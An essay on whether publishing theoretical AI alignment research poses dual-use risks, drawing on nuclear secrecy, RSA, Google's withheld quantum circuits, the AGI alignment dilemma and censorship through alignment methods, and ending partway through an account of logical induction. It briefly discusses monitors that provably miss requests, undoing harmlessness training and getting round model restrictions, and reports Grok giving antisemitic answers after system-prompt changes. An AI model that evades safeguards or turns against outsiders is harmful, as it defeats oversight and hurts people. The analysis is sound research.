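# Dual-use assessment of theoretical alignment research

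## The question, and the usual argument that theory is low-risk

AI alignment research aims to build AI systems that try to do what their designers or users want. This is the narrow technical sense of alignment given in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025). Which goals a system ought to have is a further, ethical question. Much of this research is experimental. Researchers take a trained model, change something about its training or surroundings, and measure how its behaviour changes. Theoretical alignment research involves no training and produces concepts, definitions, proofs and arguments.

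A published definition or theorem from theoretical alignment research might conceivably help someone turn an AI system against other people, or help companies build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. Researchers who consider this risk usually judge it low and publish their work, but a minority publish very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a long record of theoretical work, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results internal by default.

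Nate Soares (2018), writing for MIRI, describes the aim of the theory as "deconfusion", which means getting to the point where a person can think about a topic without constantly lapsing into nonsense. His example is infinity. At ten, he puzzled over how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, but he couldn't resolve either question. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. By twenty, he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and he could think about the subject coherently. Soares suspects that present-day ideas of "optimization", and of "aiming" it at a task, are still too confused to support safe engineering. Theory is supposed to clear up that confusion rather than serve as a blueprint.

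Four lines of work give an idea of the range:

- Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.
- Functional decision theory holds that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside other agents' predictions of it.
- The natural abstractions hypothesis holds that very different minds, observing the same world, will arrive at much the same high-level concepts, because only a small summary of an object's fine detail matters at a distance.
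- Infra-Bayesianism, a branch of the mathematical theory of learning, describes how an agent can learn and act well in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe in full, by working with sets of probability distributions and planning for the worst case.

Somebody who masters all four has learned a good deal of mathematics and philosophy, and still has no machine that does anything new.

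Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, by contrast produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run, copy or adapt the model. A thief who copies the weights therefore gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it, whereas stealing a paper on functional decision theory doesn't provide a working system.

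### Two kinds of harm

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Export-control law applies the term to goods with civilian and military applications; scientists use it more loosely. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, give the standard example of nuclear physics, which produced both energy and the atomic bomb, and then apply the term to alignment. The technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a historical event that a government wants forgotten. Their argument concerns methods that developers apply to trained models, and each method they examine needs some combination of access, computing power and skill. Filtering the data for a model's initial training takes access to the training pipeline and a great deal of computing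 power. Controlling a model while it runs, for example with hidden instructions, may take almost none. The argument assumes there is a model to control, so it does not extend to proofs without further steps.

In the debate about theory the phrase covers two harms, and it helps to keep them apart from the start.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a result or a system by people to cause harm. Nothing has to malfunction. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it, the user supplies the harmful objective and the system may simply follow instructions. The paper sums this up in a schematic function, which in simpler notation is

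$$E = f(U, A, X)$$

where $E$ is what the person can do with help, $U$ is what they could do unaided, $A$ is the capability of the system, and $X$ stands for whatever outside access the assisted process has. Nobody has measured the function, and it isn't meant for calculation. Its use is to fix the comparison. What matters is how far the assistance lifts a particular person above the level they started from, and that depends on their expertise, the task, the reliability of the model and the restrictions on its use.

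People also disagree about which uses count as harmful. Ball and Hackemann concede that societies draw the line between free speech and hate speech in different places. They reserve the word "misuse" for cases they think qualify on any definition: violations of internationally recognized human rights, and uses that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can neither see nor contest the decision.

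A capability externality is an unintended increase in AI capabilities that results from safety work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for researchers who want to judge how their work affects catastrophic risk, explains the idea with three models. Model A has a safety score and a level of general capability, which includes accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. One researcher improves only the safety score, producing model B. Another improves both the safety score and general capability, producing model C. The extra capability in model C is the externality.

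More intelligent models might avoid accidents that less intelligent ones would cause, but they might also act more destructively or serve a malicious user better. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* treats the overall effect as mixed. The concern about advancing capabilities is mostly about order, because a powerful system that arrives before anyone can control it is worse than the same system arriving ten years later, when somebody can. Differential progress means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that make it necessary.

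### Bostrom on dangerous knowledge and on openness

Both harms belong to an older and more general discussion. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He classified these hazards in two ways, and both are useful here.

Information hazards can be classified by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea. For example, a well-prepared developer may need no more guidance than the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that was already public. The weights of a dangerous model look like a data hazard. A theoretical paper contains no comparable data,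 so if it is hazardous, it will usually be because of an idea it contains or the attention it draws.

Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effect. His "enemy hazard", in which information strengthens an adversary, roughly matches misuse. His "development hazard", in which progress in a field produces capabilities with bad consequences even without an adversary, roughly matches the capability externality. His example of a development hazard is the basic research in quantum and particle physics that laid the foundations for the Manhattan Project, done by physicists many of whom had entered the profession for the joy of discovery. He also lists fields from which the pioneers of AI might benefit, including neuroscience, semiconductor physics and the foundations of probability theory. Logical induction is close to the last of these.

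Bostrom says he is cataloguing ways information can cause harm, without estimating how common or serious they are, so none of this shows how risky theory is.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expected faster progress in AI to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. For the long term, he separated the control problem (how to design systems that do what their designers intend) from the political problem (how to get the people who hold such systems to use them for the common good), and asked how different kinds of openness would affect each. Openness about science and source code tends to narrow the gap between competitors, and a leader with rivals close behind cannot stop without risking its lead. If a control mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works, a team in a tight race that spends those six months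 may lose its lead to a less careful one.

Openness about safety techniques, on the other hand, "seems unambiguously good" to Bostrom, at least if it doesn't spill over too much into the other kinds of openness. That condition matters a great deal for theory, because a theorem about how an ideal reasoner should weigh evidence may be both a contribution to safety and a piece of AI science. Bostrom's paper gives no rule for such a case.

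### Three premises

The case for publishing theory tends to appear in scattered remarks. Put together, they make an argument with three premises:

1. The result itself gives nobody a means of harm.
2. Using it in a working system takes much further work, which few people will attempt.
3. It adds more to safety than to capabilities.

Therefore open publication poses little risk.

The conclusion is about publication, and it says "little", so a remote chance of harm does not refute it.

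The first premise assumes that a theorem changes none of the terms on which misuse depends. In the schematic function above, a new result in decision theory does not change $A$, the capability of the system, gives outsiders no new access, and gives a would-be criminal no knowledge of poisons or computer networks. A pathogen's genome can help someone make the pathogen, but it is hard to say what functional decision theory would help someone do if they wanted to hurt people this year.

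The second premise rests on what researchers call the theory-practice gap, the further work needed before a theoretical idea improves a working system. Someone has to turn a definition about idealized agents into a procedure that runs on real hardware, find the pieces the theory left out, and show that the result beats existing methods. Most engineers have more useful work to do. Soares says plainly that people who build machine-learning systems do not use his own institute's work on logical induction or functional decision theory, and that the theories were never meant for them.

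The third premise is a comparison, and it allows that a result may help capabilities somewhat. Soares illustrates the favourable case with interval arithmetic, in which each operation returns a lower and an upper bound on the answer instead of a single number. Interval arithmetic takes careful thought to work out and protects the user from hidden rounding errors, but it will never make a computer multiply matrices faster. Alignment theory might similarly provide assurance while offering nothing to a person who only wants speed.

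This comparison is harder to check for theory than for experiments. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers measure a method's effect on both a safety score and stand-ins for general capability, such as accuracy at recognizing images. A proof comes with no model to measure, so its author has to argue the point in words. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper about safety in its broader social context, contains a short example of such reasoning. According to its appendix, the work could hasten general capabilities only as any comprehensive model of society might, by helping people think about how technology fits into society. That answer is reasonable for that paper, but it rests on the writers' judgment, with no measurement to support it.

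Not everyone has assumed that theory is low-risk. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalls that before MIRI published logical induction, it "tried paranoidly" to rule out any danger, although the work was a modest piece of mathematics with no engineering in it.

### How the premises can fail separately

The premises are logically independent, as a hypothetical case helps show. Suppose someone proves that a class of monitoring schemes, of the kind a company might use to catch dangerous requests to its model, must let certain requests through, and the proof shows how to write one. Publishing the proof would give attackers a means of harm. Yet building the insight into a better system might still take years, and the proof might still do more for safety than for capabilities, because companies would learn not to trust those schemes.

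A theorist might derive a small correction to the way developers train models, which any competent engineer could add in an afternoon. Difficulty would then no longer protect against misuse. But the correction might still be useless to a criminal, and its main effect might be to make models' stated confidence more accurate.

A theoretical result can favour capabilities even if the rest of the argument holds. Probability theory is a precedent, which Soares presents alongside interval arithmetic as the less comfortable possibility. Probability theory cannot pick out photographs of cats by itself, and people can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning. The theory gave nobody a weapon and needed an enormous amount of further work, but modern AI's capabilities came to depend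 on it.

The premises therefore support the argument in different ways. If a result gives someone a means of harm, a good balance between safety and capabilities doesn't remove it. With capability externalities, one premise can partly make up for the failure of another. Slow and difficult uptake limits the damage from a theory that turns out to favour capabilities, and a large gain in safety may justify publishing one that engineers adopt at once. The argument about externalities is seriously weakened when a result is easy to use and also does more for capabilities than for safety.

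## Direct misuse: harmful results, and control over an aligned system

A theoretical result can give people a means of harm in two ways. It may be harmful in itself, as a published method for opening a common lock would be. Or it may work as intended and help make AI systems follow instructions, including those from people with bad intentions. Other sciences have a long record of harmful results. The argument about obedient systems is newer, and most of the evidence for it comes from trained models.

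### Number theory, fission and ciphers

The best-known claim that a theory was too pure to hurt anyone comes from the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who took comfort in the uselessness of number theory, the study of whole numbers. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), he wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years.

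In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman built a cipher, RSA, out of it. A user picks two large prime numbers $p$ and $q$, publishes their product $n = pq$ together with an exponent $e$, and keeps secret another exponent $d$, chosen so that $ed$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$. Anyone can encrypt a message $m$ by computing $c = m^e \bmod n$. The holder of $d$ can recover it, because

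$$c^d \equiv m^{ed} \equiv m \pmod n$$

which follows from a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. Someone who could factor $n$ could work out $d$, but nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. Armies, banks and criminals have all used ciphers of this family.

Hardy was wrong about number theory, but his mistake only partly weakens the premise. Euler's theorem was in print for two centuries before it had any military use. Turning it into a cipher required electronic computers and a separate idea. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published that idea in 1976, showing that the key that encrypts a message can be public as long as the key that decrypts it stays private. Ciphers also protect people at least as often as they help them do harm.

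Hardy's case is better evidence that failing to think of a use doesn't mean there is none. He was one of the best number theorists alive, yet his forecast about his own subject was proved wrong in less than forty years. He also claimed, more broadly, that real mathematics has no effect on war, which was already false when he wrote it. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had used a theorem about permutations to reconstruct the wiring of Enigma, the German military's cipher machine. Hardy couldn't have known this, because the work was secret.

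Nuclear physics went from idea to weapon much faster. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found chemical evidence of fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. Leo Szilard, who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction years earlier, asked colleagues to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. In the United States, physicists began voluntarily withholding papers in 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that read sensitive papers before publication and asked authors to wait.

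One of the withheld papers was purely theoretical. In May 1940 Louis Turner, at Princeton, argued that the common form of uranium, after absorbing a neutron, should decay into a new element that would itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb five years later. The *Physical Review* printed Turner's paper in 1946. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish their finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. A German measurement of this absorption was too high, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead of graphite. Historians disagree about how much this hindered the German project.

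The halt in publication also created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist then in military service, noticed from foreign journals that the leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. It is unclear whether Stalin read the letter, and Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so it may have changed little, but Flerov's reasoning was sound.

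Turner's paper is a counterexample to the premise if "a means of harm" includes an idea that a government can turn into a weapon within five years. On a narrower reading it isn't one, since nobody could have hurt anyone with the paper alone, and building the bomb took the Manhattan Project, which employed more than a hundred thousand people. Szilard was worried that a hostile state with excellent physicists would read the paper, and such a state could have turned theory into a weapon soon enough to matter.

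Secrecy about fission was feasible partly because few people could do the research and most of those in Britain and America feared the same enemy. Cryptography researchers in the 1970s had no such consensus. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had until then faced little competition from universities. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing in his own name, warned a professional society that papers on cryptography might break arms-export rules. Those rules now make broad exceptions for basic research. Hellman took legal advice and presented his students' work at a conference himself to spare them the risk. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests.

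The agency's director, Bobby Inman, argued in public that open research would make foreign messages harder to read. In 1981 a study group proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing, with no obligation to take its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Academics mostly kept publishing. Their work later protected online payments and private messages, and it also made some surveillance harder, as Inman had feared.

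Secrecy wouldn't have held back the central result for long in any case. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the RSA cipher in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but academics discovered it independently in 1977.

### Google's withheld quantum circuits

The argument over publishing cryptographic results came back in 2026, this time about mathematics for a machine that nobody has built. In elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures Bitcoin and much else, the private key is a very large whole number $k$. The public key is the point

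$$Q = kP$$

that results from adding a fixed point $P$ on a curve to itself $k$ times. Computing $Q$ from $k$ is quick, but recovering $k$ from $Q$ is out of reach for ordinary computers. Shor's algorithm, a procedure for quantum computers, could do it on a large enough machine. Most of the cost lies in adding points on the curve, so a cheaper way to add points makes the whole attack cheaper.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported two versions of a quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptography. One needs at most 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the elementary operations that largely determine running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits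 would be enough on hardware similar to Google's existing processors but far larger, nearly a twentyfold reduction from earlier estimates. A machine prepared in advance could break a key in about nine minutes.

Some of the same researchers had published their attacks on RSA in full. This time they withheld the circuits because they thought detailed blueprints had become too useful to attackers. They still published their estimates of the computing resources an attack would need, since people who overestimate the difficulty may put off replacing the vulnerable cryptography. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to follow the same practice.

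Babbush and colleagues offered a zero-knowledge proof in place of the circuits. Such a proof lets a reader check that a claim is true without learning the secret behind it. They wrote a program that takes the secret circuit and checks that it adds points correctly on nine thousand random inputs. The program derives those inputs from the circuit's own bytes, so the team couldn't pick easy ones. A cryptographic tool then turns the run into a certificate that anyone can verify. The certificate shows that the circuit has the stated size and works on most inputs, which is enough for Shor's algorithm. It also reveals two general facts about the design, but specialists would have assumed both.

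Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a valid-looking proof that beat Google's on every metric, without any quantum breakthrough. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood, but anyone who accepts a proof instead of the details has to trust the code that checks it.

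About two months after Google withheld its circuits, Schrottenloher (2026) described circuits of similar cost in full in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* and released the code. His smaller version uses 1,192 qubits for the point addition, compared with Google's 1,175, but somewhat fewer gates. He said he was following the field's practice of making results reproducible, and left the arguments for secrecy to others.

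Craig Gidney, one of Google's co-authors, had expected something like this. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains that quantum circuits for different tasks share the same adders and multipliers. Four months before the proofs, Gidney's team had published a more efficient way to multiply, for an unrelated algorithm. Anyone who read both that paper and the new one could combine them, as Schrottenloher did.

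Gidney gives three reasons why the method would fail even without such a slip. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, as when the student George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. And once working machines exist, anyone who wanted the details would know from the announcement whom to threaten. He concludes that researchers should simply publish.

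The attention he predicted came in an open contest, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, competed to shrink a point-addition circuit. By 26 July the best entry had 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million gates, and the product of the two was less than half of Google's. The comparison is loose because the contest supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, which makes the task easier. A variant closer to what the attack requires used 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates, both below Google's figures. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote *ECDSA.Fail*, which published these better circuits, as well as the earlier paper that withheld Google's.

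The case is an imperfect test of secrecy because Google's team had already published the key technique, so nobody can tell how long a well-kept secret would have lasted. But it does show how a theoretical result can be harmful in itself. The circuits are complete instructions for breaking cryptography in daily use, and only the machine to run them is missing. Functional decision theory contains no such instructions. Some theorems in machine learning come closer, since they prove that attacks on certain kinds of models or safeguards exist.

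### When disclosure favours defenders

A result that helps attackers may help defenders more. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out factors that decide which effect is larger. Put as questions, they are:

- Would the attackers have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from another source?
- Can they understand it and put it to use?
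- How many more people will work on a defence once the result is public?
- Does an effective defence exist, or could someone develop one?
- How hard is it to get the defence to everyone who needs it?

In computer security, disclosing a flaw is often the better choice, because a company can write a patch and send it to users within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming the same is true in their field. If someone publishes a better way to generate convincing false messages, the weakness is in how people judge what they read, and nobody can fix that quickly.

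Google's circuits show that the factors can diverge. Attackers would probably have got the knowledge anyway, since Schrottenloher did within two months, but they could not use it yet without a quantum computer. A defence already exists in post-quantum cryptography, ciphers designed to withstand quantum attack, and some blockchains use it. Getting it to everyone is difficult. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoin behind an old type of script that exposes the public key, and many of the owners have lost their keys or abandoned the coins. Nobody can move those coins to a safer cipher on the owners' behalf.

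The Google team treated this difficulty as a reason for secrecy. Security researchers commonly withhold a flaw until the vendor has fixed it, and they wait longer when the fix is hard. But this makes sense only if the flaw will stay secret until the fix is done. Google's own target for moving to post-quantum cryptography is 2029, and Long and colleagues note that a draft from the US standards agency would disallow the older methods only after 2035. Two months of secrecy covers very little of that time. The published resource estimate gave defenders a reason to hurry, which was most of what they needed.

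These questions hardly apply to most alignment theory. Infra-Bayesianism, for example, doesn't expose a weakness in any safeguard, so there is no defence to deliver. The questions matter for a result that does expose one, like the hypothetical proof about monitoring schemes. If the company runs the monitor on its own servers, it can replace the monitor soon after reading the proof, and a short private warning before publication would remove most of the danger. If the safeguard is part of a model whose weights anyone can download, the company can't recall the copies. Publication may still be right, because users should know that the safeguard doesn't work, but no delay would let the company fix every copy.

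### Who an aligned system serves

A theorem that exposes no weakness at all might still contribute to misuse by helping alignment succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this worry for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. An AGI could be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
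2. An aligned AGI pursues the goals of the people it is aligned with.
3. Some of those people may have harmful goals, and probably nobody can be trusted with so much power.
4. Without alignment, nobody could direct the system reliably enough to carry out such goals.

Successful alignment could let people cause a catastrophe on purpose, while failed alignment could lead to one in which the system pursues its own goals and takes control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the AGI alignment dilemma.

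The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the risk of misuse follows from the meaning of "aligned", because a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this inference is too hasty. The people at risk are those outside the group whose goals the system serves, since nothing in the system's goals protects them. If that group includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside it, and the definition alone no longer implies misuse.

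Alignment also comes in degrees and kinds. A system might be aligned well enough that it doesn't seize power, but not well enough to carry out an elaborate criminal plan. Its goals might also match its operators' current goals but not change when theirs do, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call static alignment. The goals of a dynamically aligned system change with its operators' goals, so they can use it for longer and more complicated schemes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that whether alignment research raises the risk of misuse is an empirical question, and that the answer will differ between techniques.

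Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, usually to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training works against misuse, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without training for helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. A small amount of further training can also undo the harmlessness training. The developers of constitutional AI, a variant in which a language model supplies much of the feedback by applying written principles, acknowledged that their method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

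How much a technique matters depends on who can apply it. Any user can try to bypass a model's restrictions with prompts. Retraining the model requires at least access to a service that offers it, and changing its internal activations requires access to the model itself. Designers have the most access and can replace a system's goals using the same techniques they used to align it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a malevolent government, corporation or dictator might coerce designers into doing so. A broadly defined $A$ is therefore less reassuring, because even if a company aligns its system with everyone's interests, a later owner can realign it with the interests of a few.

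If an AGI had a stable goal of refusing harmful requests, misuse would usually fail, because the AGI would by definition be more capable than the people making the requests. But customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and some safety research also works toward compliant systems. For example, a corrigible system accepts correction from outside, so a person who can correct it can also repurpose it.

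The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is more plausible for long plans than for single acts. A dictator who wanted to run a country through an AGI would need it to follow instructions for years. Somebody who wanted one dangerous piece of information would need it to comply only once, and a partly aligned system might do that. So a modest improvement in alignment could make the worst forms of misuse possible while changing little about the ordinary ones. It could also make ordinary misuse harder, if it made the system better at refusing bad requests. The paper calls the matter speculative and claims only that some influential techniques plausibly raise the risk.

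They don't think misuse is a reason to give up on alignment, even if every technique increased it, because alignment might reduce the risk from misaligned AI by more. They want technical alignment papers to include a short assessment of whether the new technique makes it easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse AI. They also favour work that might avoid the tradeoff, such as robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. But they note that if a perfectly robust system starts with bad goals, nobody can redirect it.

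### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

The argument about AGI concerns a form of AI that doesn't exist. Ball and Hackemann make a related argument about chatbots in use today and support it with cases. In their view, whoever defines the values decides whether the result is a safer model or a censored one.

The clearest evidence concerns post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model how to respond. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

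Other cases involve controls on a model that is already running. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a separate filter caught it. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" outputs he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. Grok later promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa, apparently because of changes to its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. Another instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. Musk did control the model, but clumsily, and a better alignment technique would presumably have given him more of what he wanted.

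These cases don't all count equally against alignment research. A filter that looks for forbidden words depends little on it. Ball and Hackemann also report that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the available Chinese text has already passed through state censorship. This happens without anyone applying an alignment technique to cause it. The paper also presents the sceptics' argument that a government can simply ban the models it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones. But a ban also deprives the country of a useful product. Alignment methods let a government have a capable chatbot that stays silent on chosen subjects, so here the research does seem to give censors something new.

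Ball and Hackemann nevertheless oppose halting the research. They point to reported suicides linked to missing or faulty alignment, and they expect criminals and terrorists to find unguarded models much more useful. As systems act with less supervision, mistakes in their goals will do more direct damage, and they consider secure alignment critical for AGI. Instead of a halt, they prefer outside audits, competition between models, and users who know that a model may be withholding information.

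They also present the case for stopping. Someone with libertarian views may doubt that developers should decide what adults can read, and may value tricks that get around a model's restrictions, much as people under repressive governments value software that gets around internet censorship. On that view, every improvement in alignment makes the restrictions harder to get around. The disagreement depends on whether one fears unguarded models more than the people who would control guarded ones, and technical work alone can't settle that.

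### Theorems that steer and theorems that describe

Neither paper is about theorems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider only research that uses experiments or is at least motivated by empirical data. Both papers' arguments apply to theory only to the extent that a theorem would help someone control a system.

Some theorems would. Suppose a theorist proves that a training procedure $T$ can give a system any goal from some class $G$:

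$$\text{for every } g \in G,\quad T(g) \text{ pursues } g$$

The statement holds no matter who chooses $g$. If $G$ is broad enough to be useful, it will almost certainly contain harmful goals, and the guarantee covers those too. The theory of corrigibility has the same structure, with the person controlling the system in place of $g$. A theorist could try to prove a narrower result, such as that $T$ works only for goals that respect everyone's interests. That would require a mathematical definition of everyone's interests, which nobody has, and it would also have to rule out a later owner swapping the goal by changing one of the proof's assumptions.

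Theorems that describe a system have no place to specify a goal. Knowing all about logical induction and the natural abstractions hypothesis would not enable someone to make an AI system obey. Infra-Bayesianism is harder to classify because it covers how well an agent can pursue a goal that somebody has given it. But this concerns the agent's ability, not whether it serves its operator, so any risk is mainly a capability externality.

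Verification research could help people misuse a model or help others detect the misuse. A verification theorem might show that a system passes a certain check only if it meets a written specification. A censor could write the specification and demand proof that a model never mentions a particular massacre. The check wouldn't make the model comply, but it would let the censor confirm whether the engineers had succeeded. Outsiders could use the same mathematics to find out whether a company had given its model a hidden loyalty. Ball and Hackemann's remedy includes letting users verify what values a model has been aligned with and what it suppresses. Who benefits depends largely on who can run the check, and a method that requires full access to the model favours its owner.

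Methods for describing a network can also be used to control it. In representation engineering, one of the techniques that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss, researchers first train a classifier to detect what a network's internal activity represents, such as honesty. They then insert that representation to make the model more honest, or an opposing one to make it less honest. Going from reading the model to changing it was a short step, taken by researchers experimenting on trained networks. A purely mathematical account of how networks represent concepts could make the same step easier for others.

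The assessment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask for would therefore be easy to write for many theoretical papers. An author could state whether the result leaves the goal open, who would choose it, and what access to a system that person would need. One sentence is enough for logical induction. A theorem about steering needs a longer assessment, and noting that the paper contains no working system isn't enough. Such a theorem gives nobody control today because no engineer can run $T$ on a frontier model with the guarantee intact. If engineers learn to do so, the theorem will be equally useful to good and bad owners.

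## Effort and obscurity as protection

The second premise is that a theoretical result takes a great deal of further work to use, and that few people will attempt that work. Logical induction is a good test of the first claim because it comes with a complete algorithm, so anyone can see what running it would involve. The second claim depends on who reads alignment theory and what they do with it. There is little data on this, but alignment researchers have debated it in some detail.

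### A market in unproved theorems

A person who knows which program a computer runs can still be unsure what it will print. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, which they can't work out by thinking. Or they may know the input but not have done the calculation that would settle the output, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to define sensible probabilities for the second kind of uncertainty.

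Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as a digit that someone could calculate but hasn't. If $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. In logic, every mathematical truth follows from any statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would do better to give 7 a probability of 10%.

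The paper starts instead from a stock market in which every mathematical sentence $\varphi$ has a share that pays one dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for each share every day, and the price on day $n$, written $P_n(\varphi)$, is the reasoner's probability for $\varphi$. A slow, reliable process publishes theorems as they are proved, much as a community of mathematicians might.

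A trader is a computer program that produces a strategy each day. A strategy is a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day $t$, the trader has risked at most $t/2$ dollars, and from then on it gains 50 cents every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploiting the market. To define it in general, let a world $W$ be a way of marking every sentence true or false that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved by day $n$. Let $V_n(W)$ be the value of the trader's shares and cash after day $n$ if $W$ is correct. The trader exploits the market if these values have a floor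 but no ceiling:

$$V_n(W) \ge -c \ \text{ for some fixed } c \text{ and all } n, W, \qquad \sup_{n,W} V_n(W) = \infty$$

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A trader can profit even from shares that never pay out. Suppose mathematicians can prove "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but can never prove either part alone. A trader buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for five dollars in total. Once "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is proved, the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every world consistent with the proof. A market that kept offering those prices would lose without limit. This is partly why, as *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* points out, a logical inductor assigns useful prices even to statements that nobody ever proves or disproves.

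This condition implies that the prices settle down over time and, in the limit, obey the ordinary laws of probability. If no fast program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices become high, often long before anyone could prove them. In each case, a trader could make money if the prices failed to reflect the pattern.

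### Building the market, and running it

Showing that such a market exists is harder than defining one, because it has to withstand infinitely many traders at once. The construction has three parts.

1. A routine called Budgeter scales back a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a set amount.
2. A second routine, TradingFirm, adds up the orders of these budgeted traders, bringing in more of them each day. Nobody knows in advance how much a trader must risk before it starts to win, so the firm includes each trader at many different budgets. The weights shrink fast enough to keep the firm's total possible loss finite. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.
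3. MarketMaker then looks at the firm's strategy for the day and sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The third step contains the main idea. Let $T_\varphi(p)$ be the number of shares of $\varphi$ that the firm would buy at prices $p$, with a negative number for a sale. Now adjust each price by the rule

$$p'_\varphi = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p_\varphi + T_\varphi(p))\bigr)$$

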